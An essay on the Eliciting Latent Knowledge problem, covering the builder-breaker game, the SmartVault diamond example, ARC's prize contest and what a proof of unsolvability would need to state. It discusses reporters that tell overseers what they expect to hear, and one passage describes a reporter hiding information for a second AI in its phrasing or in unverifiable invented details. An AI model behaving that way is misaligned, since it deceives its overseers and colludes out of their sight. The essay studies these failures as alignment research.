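# Stating worst-case alignment problems precisely enough to prove them unsolvable

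## The builder-breaker game and what it leaves informal

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Most work in the field is empirical. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and try to fix it. A smaller group works on theory, looking for training methods that hold up in the worst case. A method solves a worst-case problem only if it works in every admissible case, however unlikely. Computer scientists routinely hold ordinary algorithms to this standard, and they consider a sorting program incorrect if it mishandles even one list in a billion.

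Computer scientists can prove that some problems have no solution of a given kind. Worst-case alignment seems like a candidate for such a proof, because for at least one well-known problem, researchers have found a way for every proposed method to fail. But these failures prove nothing about untried methods. A proof that covers those must specify exactly what a method is, what counts as failure, which cases are allowed and how much computing power each party gets.

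Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the well-known problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on alignment theory. They also described their method for working on it, a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case in which it fails.

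### The SmartVault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a learned model called the predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should rate well.

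Some of those action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. A human who sees only the video cannot tell these outcomes apart, and the search procedure picks whatever rates well. Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would help against a system that can carry out sophisticated plans, and they dislike an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's AI.

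If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, then the tampering must appear somewhere in its computation. Their solution is to attach a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The humans ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, they reject the plan, without needing to understand how the theft would have worked. This solution depends on getting a reporter that answers honestly.

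### One round

The builder starts with the strategy most people would try first. A weak AI runs the vault, so humans can follow everything that happens. Humans answer questions about these simple episodes, and the reporter is trained on their answers. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that humans cannot follow. This hope is reasonable on its face, because the predictor already models what is happening, and the easiest way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

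The breaker replies with a test case, a description of a world in which this goes wrong. The breaker only has to fill in the relevant details, which here are how the predictor and the humans think. In this test case, both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest, which is called inference. The predictor and the humans have different nets. The humans might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

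Two reporters are possible in this world. The direct translator uses the predictor's model of the world. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable accordingly. The human simulator uses almost none of that model. It works out what a human would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer.

*T*(*x*, *q*) is the direct translator's answer to question *q* about situation *x*, and *H*(*x*, *q*) is the human simulator's. The builder chose training situations that humans understand fully, so *T*(*x*, *q*) = *H*(*x*, *q*) on every training example. The loss, which training reduces, depends here only on the answers, so loss(*T*) = loss(*H*). The two reporters give different answers only where a plan fools the human, and the builder cannot add such examples to the training set because humans would label them wrongly. If the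 training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not, so the simulator gets the lower loss.

The breaker has shown only that the two reporters get the same loss, assuming perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find (gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss). They treat the possibility of failure as enough to require the builder to argue that the strategy won't fail or propose another. That rule is sensible for a research group that wants a method it can trust, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants a theorem, because showing that the loss doesn't exclude the bad reporter is weaker than showing that training produces it.

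### The rules

A full round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and then finding an inconsistency, or by arguing that training would arrive at the good reporter after all.

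If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, although in practice the players often let the builder revise the desired reporter first. The builder can't win the fifth step by arguing only that the breaker's counterexample is improbable.

In the report's next exchange, the builder has a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets training questions wrong. The breaker responds with a bad reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, like a very patient observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This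 reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors missing from the human net.

To win a round the breaker must argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which comes to three claims.

The model understands the question. Christiano and colleagues say it would be enough for this if the model could predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.

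The breaker needs a case where the model's answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete that a human can easily understand, and the case should be a central example of it. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is plainly a robbery, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years raises a puzzle about identity, so it would not make a convincing counterexample.

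The model gives a wrong answer despite having information that contradicts it. The clearest sign of this is that it correctly predicts an event's observable effects but answers that the event did not happen.

In the SmartVault case, all three seem easy to grant. A predictor that can foresee both a convincing fake on the pedestal and how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room" has what it needs to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted task the narrow version of ELK. It excludes borderline cases and deeply confusing situations, and they would count it as real progress if the breaker's only remaining counterexamples to some strategy were borderline cases.

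### The problem statement

An appendix to the report restates the problem in notation. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would build if they ignored the problem. The benchmark has an architecture *M*<sub>θ</sub> with adjustable parameters θ, a loss function ℒ(*M*<sub>θ</sub>), and an optimisation algorithm that picks parameters θ\* to make the loss small. The builder must supply a modified architecture and a modified training procedure. The architecture must keep the same inputs and outputs, but also be able to answer a question *Q* in natural language after producing its other outputs. The training procedure must use a similar amount of computation to the benchmark's.

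The trained result has to satisfy three requirements:

- It runs in similar time to the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
- When asked *Q*, it gives an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than some other answer *A*′.

The requirements on running time and loss are almost mathematical. "Similar" is not given a number, though it could be, and elsewhere Christiano and colleagues say they want only a small amount of extra computation, ideally growing more slowly than the computation the benchmark itself uses. Without these limits, the builder might use enough AI-assisted science to teach the humans everything the predictor has learned, and several of the breaker's best replies would no longer apply.

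The requirement on answers is central to the exercise, but it is stated informally, with its key word in quotation marks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer some informal signs that a model knows something, decline to call them a definition, and do not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. Until then, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They argue that the existing strategies fail so plainly that nobody needs the definition to see it. Four and a half years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still described the field as having lacked a precise formal framework for ELK, and offered one.

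### Vagueness on credit

The players deliberately leave many details unspecified. A builder usually starts with a broad idea, such as labelling only the examples that humans are sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that proves hard, the builder fills in details to make the breaker's job easier. To keep this from being mere talk, the players should always be able to make a step more precise if someone asks. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague step to one in a mathematical proof that a mathematician leaves informal because they expect that they could formalise it. If they could not make a vague counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

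Christiano and colleagues keep this promise once at some length, in an appendix that replaces the diamond example with Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change by fixed rules depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The appendix gives both reporters as short programs. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to an object and adds up the probability of the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator extracts the block totals, runs the human's inference on them and reports the result.

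Writing out the programs makes it possible to compare their sizes. The translator must contain the full pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator must contain the rules by which humans expect objects to behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that these grow more slowly. If so, once the objects are large enough, a penalty on complicated reporters would fall more heavily on the translator, which is the honest reporter. This shows that this particular counterexample can support a more precise argument. However, several functions in the programs consist only of a comment describing what they should return, and much of the example's clarity comes from stipulating that the predictor's beliefs are an explicit list of histories with probabilities.

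A mathematician who skips a step knows what the full version would look like, because the definitions and rules of inference already exist. The builder-breaker game doesn't have these, as Christiano had largely conceded some months earlier. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), an essay on the same way of working, he called the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" and gave that as a reason for more scepticism about alignment than about other theoretical problems. A computer scientist who thinks up a hard case for a graph algorithm can list every vertex and edge if pressed, but nobody can describe a story about the world that completely, because too much is going on in it. Christiano thought the difference was usually one of degree in practice, and he cited cryptography as a precedent. Early cryptographers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a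 secret, and those stories only gradually became formal definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents to anyone with limited computing power). On this view, alignment hasn't reached its definitions yet. The precedent is encouraging, but cryptography is a field that did eventually find its definitions, and alignment may not.

Readers raised the same issue in the forum discussion that ARC opened when it released the report. When one reader asked what it means for there to be no ambiguity about the diamond, one of the authors answered that they had no precise definition, and that they trusted their definitions more for judging a given counterexample than as formal statements. The author added that precise definitions might still turn out to be very useful for solving the problem. Another reader asked whether there was any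 evidence that ELK is decidable, that is, whether some algorithm could always settle it. That question had no answer as ELK stood, because decidability applies only to problems with specified inputs and correct outputs, and nobody had specified these for ELK.

### What the players hoped for

Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end with either a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano's earlier essay describes an outcome similar to the second. If every strategy looks doomed, he tries to merge the separate failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, and he counts success at that as a victory too.

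Such a test case would be valuable, but it would not be a proof. "Every algorithm they can think of" is a finite list drawn up by particular people, and people can abandon an intuition without having proved anything. Even if a test case resisted years of attempts, somebody might think of a strategy that works the next year. In 2021 the authors did not believe they had even such a test case. They thought several of their ideas could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and that nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty, if there was one.

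At the time, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. His co-authors held different views. Cotra said in the forum discussion that, as she understood it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, was quite sceptical that a worst-case solution exists.

ARC then opened the game to the public. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered at least $5,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would "need to specify something new" to defeat it. An idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC warned entrants that the rules of the game were not fully precise. According to *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals in early 2022. ARC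 awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals, including the ones it paid for. Sam Marks, for example, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. In a series of hypothetical thefts, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the human doesn't see it. The direct translator's answers barely change from one theft to the next, while the human simulator's answer flips when the screen becomes invisible. The proposal would therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. The breaker replied with a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the predictor's internal state only slightly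 but greatly changes the world it describes, so the honest reporter is the one whose answers jump.

Judging the entries forced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to decide when a counterexample is new, and its rules had no test for that. A common proposal was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task. A reporter can cheat by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of phrasing. ARC judged that this trick is essentially always available and assumes nothing extra about the world, so entries that failed against it got an honourable mention. Entries that blocked the trick failed against a subtler one, in which the reporter hides the information in invented details that humans cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This second trick required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so those entries got prizes.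 For another family of entries, the existing counterexample worked after small changes. ARC described the result as technically different but identical in structure, so it was unclear whether those entries should get a prize. Most of them, though, had other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

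## What a proof of unsolvability has to state

To prove that a worst-case problem has no solution, one has to prove a sentence of this form: for every strategy in a class *S*, there is an instance in a class *I* on which the failure condition holds. With *F*(*s*, *i*) standing for "strategy *s* fails on instance *i*", this is

∀*s* ∈ *S* ∃*i* ∈ *I* : *F*(*s*, *i*)

The strategy class *S* is the set of methods that the proof covers. The instance class *I* is the set of worlds, models or functions from which the breaker may choose a counterexample. The failure condition *F* is a formal test that marks an outcome as a definite failure. It doesn't have to define success in full, because the breaker can stick to outcomes that are clearly bad.

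A record of defeated proposals proves the same statement for a much smaller *S*. If the breaker had beaten every entry in ARC's contest, *S* would have 197 members. An impossibility proof has to rely on something that all members of *S* share, such as the evidence they receive or the fact that they are computer programs, because it can't examine methods one at a time.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

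A proof of unsolvability has to show that for every strategy there is an instance on which it fails. The breaker sees the strategy before choosing the instance, so different strategies may fail on different instances. The claim that every strategy fails on the same instance is much stronger, and it is usually false even for problems that are provably impossible.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that any algorithm *f* that reads the description of an AI agent, always halts, and predicts either "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about some agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs *f* on its own description and then does the opposite. If *f* predicts "unsafe", the agent runs a harmless program, and if *f* predicts "safe", it runs a dangerous one. But no single agent makes every such algorithm wrong. Any agent is either safe or unsafe,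 so one of two trivial algorithms, the one that always says "safe" or the one that always says "unsafe", is right about it.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) follows the same pattern. For any AI verifier that always terminates and is calibrated, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the verifier always abstains on it. The program's construction depends on the verifier.

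The order can also make the builder's task look easier than it is. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent for which no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether that input will make the agent run something dangerous. Yet for every length *N*, there is a correct table of the dangerous inputs shorter than *N*, because the list is finite. They prove that no algorithm can produce these tables when given *N*, so the existence of each table doesn't help a builder who has to commit to one method in advance.

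### Four verdicts

A problem is unsolved if nobody has proved that some strategy works or that every strategy fails. ELK as Christiano and colleagues posed it is unsolved. A problem is impossible if someone has proved the sentence above, and that result applies to the particular *S*, *I* and *F* in the proof. It is impossible given an assumption if the proof needs an extra premise that nobody has proved, usually that some computation would take too long. If the premise is false, the theorem is still correct but rules nothing out.

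The remaining verdict is that the sentence is undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, cites an example from machine learning, in which the axioms can neither prove nor refute that a certain learning problem can be solved.

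Computer scientists also use "undecidable" in another sense, and most claims that alignment is undecidable use this one. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable in this sense if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Only an infinite family can be undecidable. For a single question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm, even if nobody knows which. So "Can any strategy solve ELK?", once made precise, could be undecidable from the axioms but not in the computer scientist's sense.

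*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that is easy to misread. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It does no harm in tests of up to a million steps, but nobody has settled the conjecture, so whether the program is safe is still an unsolved question. A proof of the conjecture would settle it.

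### Two worlds with the same evidence

Alignment researchers use three main methods to prove a problem unsolvable. They find worlds that the builder can't tell apart, show that a solution would also solve a problem already proven impossible, or show that applying a solution repeatedly would yield an absurd result.

The SmartVault gives a small example of indistinguishable worlds. The owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. In world A it is. In world B a thief has replaced it with a fake that looks the same on camera. The builder gets the same video, sensor readings, and labeled training examples in both worlds. The builder's method may process this evidence in any way, including with randomness and any amount of computation, but it must then answer yes or no.

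Let *p* be the probability that the method answers yes. It depends only on the evidence, which is the same in both worlds, so *p* is the same in both too. The method is right with probability *p* in world A and 1 − *p* in world B. These add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2. A method that always says yes, for example, is never right in world B. Tossing a fair coin is right with probability 1/2 in both worlds, and no method has a better worst case.

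Here *S* contains every method whose answer depends only on this evidence, *I* contains just A and B, and *F* is the condition that the method is right with probability at most 1/2. The proof covers infinitely many methods in a few lines. It also depends on the order of the quantifiers, because neither world makes every method fail. "Always say yes" is perfect in world A, and "always say no" is perfect in world B.

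The proof fails if the builder gets evidence that tends to differ between the two worlds. A second camera doesn't help if the fake looks the same on it, and neither does a faster computer or a million more videos of the same kind. A probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat might be enough, since diamond conducts heat far better than glass. Suppose the probe reads "diamond" 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B. A builder who repeats the reading is right with probability 0.9 in both worlds.

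Let *d* be the largest difference, over all sets of readings, between a set's probability in one world and its probability in the other. In general, the two success probabilities add up to at most 1 + *d*, so the lower one is at most (1 + *d*)/2. When the evidence is identical, *d* = 0 and the bound is 1/2 again. For the probe, *d* = 0.8 and the bound is 0.9, which is exactly what the builder achieves. The argument still matters when the evidence is only nearly identical, because with *d* = 0.01 no method can guarantee a success probability above 0.505 in both worlds.

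Brcic and Yampolskiy treat results of this kind as a separate class. They arise when some process turns different hidden causes into the same observable data, so more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the causes. One of their examples is working out what causes what from observations alone.

The two-world proof applies to ELK only if the identical evidence is the feedback that the builder uses to choose between reporters. It can't be the evidence available to the reporter, because that includes the predictor's internal computation. If the computation differs between worlds A and B, the evidence isn't identical and the proof doesn't apply. If the computation is the same in both, the predictor doesn't know about the swap either, so a wrong answer isn't a failure to report what it knows. The ELK impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues uses identical feedback in this way for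 feedback-based strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour.

### Reduction to the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly every time. A reduction from the halting problem proves another problem unsolvable by showing that a solution to it would also solve the halting problem.

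Pérez-Acle applies a reduction to a gatekeeper that has to decide, from a program's code, whether the program will ever open a safe. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *M* on *w* and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if *M* stops on *w*, so a gatekeeper that was right about every program would solve the halting problem. Unlike the owner in the two-world example, this gatekeeper has all the information it needs, since it knows the rule and can read all the code. Even with unlimited time, it can't always reach a correct verdict.

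Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. It says that no algorithm decides a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. A property of behaviour depends on what a program does when it runs and not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property, and some program *b* has it. Given a program *a* and an input *i*, write a new program that first runs *a* on *i* and then behaves like *b*. The new program has the property exactly if *a* stops on *i*. (If the program that runs forever does have the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

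Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and says whether the output is acceptable. "Every output satisfies the judge" is a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no algorithm can decide it for an arbitrary AI. As they note, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied a similar reduction, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, to whether an AI will cause harm and whether anyone can contain it.

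Pérez-Acle adds that the impossibility can be one-sided. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation of the rule "never open the safe", but no method can confirm every program that obeys it. For the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm every program that breaks the rule, and none can confirm every program that obeys it.

These theorems are correct, but they concern procedures that assess programs. In the form given earlier, *S* is the set of those procedures, *I* is the set of all programs, and *F* is the condition that the procedure gives a wrong verdict or none. In the alignment problem, *S* is instead the set of ways to build an AI system, and *F* is the condition that the resulting system misbehaves. Someone building a system needs one good program and a proof that it is good, not a procedure that can judge every program. For example,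 a program that prints "no" and stops will never open the safe, and anyone can check this by reading it.

Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They describe their work as rephrasing established theorems, and most of it is about how to build systems that the theorems don't apply to. They propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary feed-forward neural network, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, running it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and showing every output to the judge would settle whether the network is aligned, although this would take far too long for a realistic *L*.

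Melo and colleagues also describe a method that takes less work. The system runs the network and passes the output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts the combined system's output on every input, and nobody has to analyse the network. The network does have to halt, because otherwise the judge has no output to assess. An agent that runs a model in a loop with no fixed end can break this condition, so they suggest a counter that forces the loop into a final state after a set number of steps.

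They go too far in saying that guaranteeing that a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program *M* for *n* steps, and opens the safe if *M* has stopped by then. This program halts on every input. But it keeps the safe closed on every input if and only if *M* never stops, and no general procedure can determine that. The inputs also need a length limit, as in the neural network example.

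A bigger limitation is that the filter depends on a judge, and the owner of the SmartVault doesn't have one. The filter shows that undecidability isn't what makes ELK hard, but it doesn't make ELK any easier. Melo and colleagues say that decidability doesn't solve alignment, and that in practice the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Some recent work draws stronger conclusions from the same theorems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues partly from undecidability results that even alignment to a concrete target is "not solvable". The essay also says that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and it defends a narrower claim than its title, that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from the halting problem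 and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. If a system can run any program, no algorithm predicts its behaviour on every input. It doesn't follow that nobody can predict its behaviour on the inputs it will actually get, or that a capable system must be able to run any program without a time limit.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the claim more carefully, saying that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once. A builder can give up completeness and accept that some safe systems will never be certified. Pérez-Acle shows that any rulebook of *n* bits that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of only about *n* bits. This is a nuisance for a gatekeeper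 who has to accept submissions from everyone, but a builder can usually write a different program.

A more practical objection is that developers may not accept the restrictions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists restricting the class of agents as one way around undecidability, but sets it aside because people are unlikely to do it. This forecast may well be right, but no theorem supports it.

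How often hard programs turn up is a separate question. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the trouble comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one simple kind of machine, one procedure decides halting for almost all programs, though this is because almost all of them run off the end of the machine's tape. These results don't help when an adversary chooses the program, and they are hardly needed when a careful builder does. Training is somewhere in between, because the developer chooses the architecture and the data, but gradient descent sets the parameters and produces a program that nobody wrote. The developer can ensure that this program halts and has finite inputs, so whether it satisfies a given judge is decidable, though checking could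 take longer than anyone can wait.

### Applying a solution until it becomes absurd

The remaining route assumes that a solution exists and applies it repeatedly. For example, suppose a program makes every non-empty file at least one bit shorter without losing any information. Running it repeatedly would reduce any million-bit file to the empty file within a million rounds. Undoing the same number of rounds would then recover the original from the empty file. But with at most a million possible numbers of rounds, this could recover at most a million different files, and there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> files of that length, so the program can't exist.

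In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint (2022) tried to find an argument like this for ontology identification, a central problem in ELK. Ontology identification means finding the parts of a model's computation that correspond to a given human concept, such as "the diamond is in the vault". In an ontology mismatch, the model describes the world in terms that don't correspond to human concepts.

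Flint considers a question that has a true yes-or-no answer in every case in some set *C*, and an "easy set" *E* of cases that humans can label perfectly. The method gets labelled examples from *E* and a predictor whose internal computation contains what is needed. It has to produce a reporter with two guarantees:

- Safety: the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- Generalisation: the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside *E*.

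Without the safety guarantee, random answers would qualify. Without generalisation, so would a memorised list of the training examples.

Together they allow a loop. The reporter's yes answers are guaranteed to be right, so the builder can add the new ones to the easy set, collect other kinds of sensor data, train another predictor and run the method again. The builder keeps all the reporters and answers yes whenever any of them does, and these yes answers are still always right. Flint claims that if a suitable predictor exists for as long as there are cases outside the easy set, the loop can't stop until it answers every case in *C* correctly. This condition is slightly too strong. If the true answer to every remaining case is no, a safe reporter can't answer yes to any of them, so no predictor is suitable. This is easy to repair, because by then the reporters have found every case where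 the true answer is yes.

Flint finds the end point absurd. In strange enough situations, people have to decide how to extend their concepts, and they decide based on what they care about. In the discussion below the post, Flint imagines robotic surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ is healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirror-imaging a diamond would be harmless. To know when to answer yes to "is the dog healthy?" and "is the diamond in the vault?", a system would need to know a lot about what people value in dogs and diamonds, but the training set contained only factual questions about easy cases. Flint asks where that knowledge could have come from, and acknowledges that the argument is not a formal impossibility result.

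Readers found several gaps, one of which came from Flint's second example, a classifier that decides whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains only essays below a certain length, and each round extends the method to essays with one more blank space at the end. The classifier answers new cases correctly in every round, so every round meets both guarantees. But after infinitely many rounds, it has learned only to ignore trailing spaces. Flint agreed that the method would need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. With a share of 10%, about 0.5% of the cases would be left after 50 rounds. But a guarantee like that is much harder to believe in, so we would learn less from ruling it out about methods that people might build.

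The safety guarantee also has to be perfect. One reader supposed that the predictor is wrong once in 1,024 cases and that the loop adds about half a million cases one at a time. The chance of labeling every case correctly is then about 10<sup>−223</sup>. Flint suggested combining several reporters, trained on camera, lidar and microphone data, and trusting only the answers they all agree on. This works if their mistakes are independent, but the reader replied that different sensors still observe the same world.

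Other readers objected that the loop can't create information, since its later labels all derive from the original data. Flint accepted this and replied that the original data might already contain enough information, in which case the loop is only a slow way of extracting it. This seems right, so conservation of information alone doesn't produce a contradiction.

One commenter proposed replacing the loop with two worlds that have the same easy cases and the same labels but opposite answers for some hard case *x*. A reporter that is never allowed a false yes has to say no to *x* in both. Flint objected that the same argument would show that a classifier can't learn to tell cats from dogs. But ordinary classifiers are allowed to make mistakes, and Flint uses that difference in the appendix to explain why a hardness result for ontology identification wouldn't rule out statistical learning.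 The two-world argument looks sound if the instance class contains both worlds. Someone who believes that human concepts are natural enough for the easy cases to determine them would exclude one of the worlds, and then the proof fails.

The most serious objection is that *C* changes during the argument. At the start it contains only cases where the question has a clear answer, but the absurdity at the end depends on cases that the concept doesn't settle, where people have to decide what they meant. If *C* leaves those cases out, a reporter that answers everything in *C* isn't absurd, and it is roughly what ELK asks for. If *C* includes them, it was doubtful even before anyone ran the loop that every case has a true answer, or that a suitable predictor always exists. Flint replies that a reporter that answers only the clear cases must know which cases are clear, and that this also takes knowledge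 of human values. That may be true, but nobody has turned it into a contradiction like the one with the compressed files.

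## Defining failure when "knowledge" has no definition

An ELK strategy fails if the trained model gives a wrong answer despite knowing better, and nobody has defined "knowing better". An impossibility proof needs a formal failure condition *F*, but the breaker can state one with much less than a full definition.

Suppose the breaker finds a formal condition *F* that guarantees failure in the informal sense people care about, so that nobody would dispute that a strategy fails on any instance where it meets *F*. Then a proof that every strategy meets *F* on some instance also proves that every strategy really fails on some instance, even if *F* misses most failures.

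Proving that a strategy works is harder. The builder needs a formal condition that guarantees success, and has to show that it holds on every instance. Showing that *F* never holds isn't enough, because the strategy might fail in one of the ways that *F* misses.

The breaker still has to choose *F* with care. If *F* covers cases that aren't failures, the theorem may be true but irrelevant to ELK. If *F* is too strict, some strategies will never count as failing, and there is no theorem. The choice hardly mattered for the early ELK strategies, because a plain robbery defeated them. An impossibility proof also has to defeat the best strategies, and the cases that defeat those may well be ones where people disagree about what the model knows.

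### Seven signs that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues list seven features of a convincing counterexample. A model has answered question *Q* with *A*, although *A*′ was the better answer.

1. The question is plainly about something in the world, *Z*, and its meaning is clear in this situation and in all the relevant training examples.
2. *A* and *A*′ are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity or the vagueness of its definition.
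3. *Z* has observable effects, and humans roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how humans use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer *Q* correctly where humans could work out *Z*, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. *Z* matters for the loss. The best output depends on *Z*, and the possible outputs would have scored very differently if *Z* had been different.
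6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with *Z*, and the model gets a lower loss because of this correlation.
7. On this particular input, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have if *A* had been the better answer, and the same feature is the reason.

They would count a case that clearly has all seven items as compelling evidence against a strategy, although a model could know something without meeting all of them. They don't know how to define the items exactly, or how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. They can also imagine a case with all seven in which the model intuitively didn't know, and they would expect the builder to argue that it didn't. So they don't call the list sufficient for knowledge, which an impossibility proof would need it to be.

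They don't give an example of such a case, but suppose the predictor has a feature that registers when a door's motor runs. Thieves nearly always use that door, and the motor makes the picture shake, so the feature correlates with theft and helps the predictor forecast the video. When the motor runs during a real theft, it is unclear whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone or only that the picture will shake. A strict reader of the sixth item could reply that the feature's correlation with the motor lowers the loss and its correlation with theft is incidental. Settling that requires an exact definition of what it means for a correlation to lower the loss.

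A theorem would also need numbers for phrases like "very different" and "much lower". Those are easy to supply, but choosing the situations over which to measure a correlation is harder. A feature might coincide with theft in 99% of training situations but in none of those where a stronger AI picks the plan.

A theorem must then specify which functions of the network's activations count as features. Suppose the predictor's input includes an encrypted message containing the thief's plan. With unlimited computing power, one could decrypt the message from the activations, so some function of the activations correlates perfectly with the theft, even if the predictor never decrypted anything. The requirement that the feature lower the loss should exclude this function. To apply that requirement, the theorem could specify an experiment, such as overwriting the feature's value and measuring how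 much the loss rises, and limit the computation allowed for reading the feature from the activations.

The hardest gap to fill is the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In the standard SmartVault robbery, the thief leaves a perfect fake, and the predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond. If the diamond had stayed where it was, the video would have looked the same and the forecast would have scored just as well, so the seventh item fails in the central example. The item holds if the comparison is instead with a world where the alarm went off and guards caught the thief on camera. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", which leaves this choice open.

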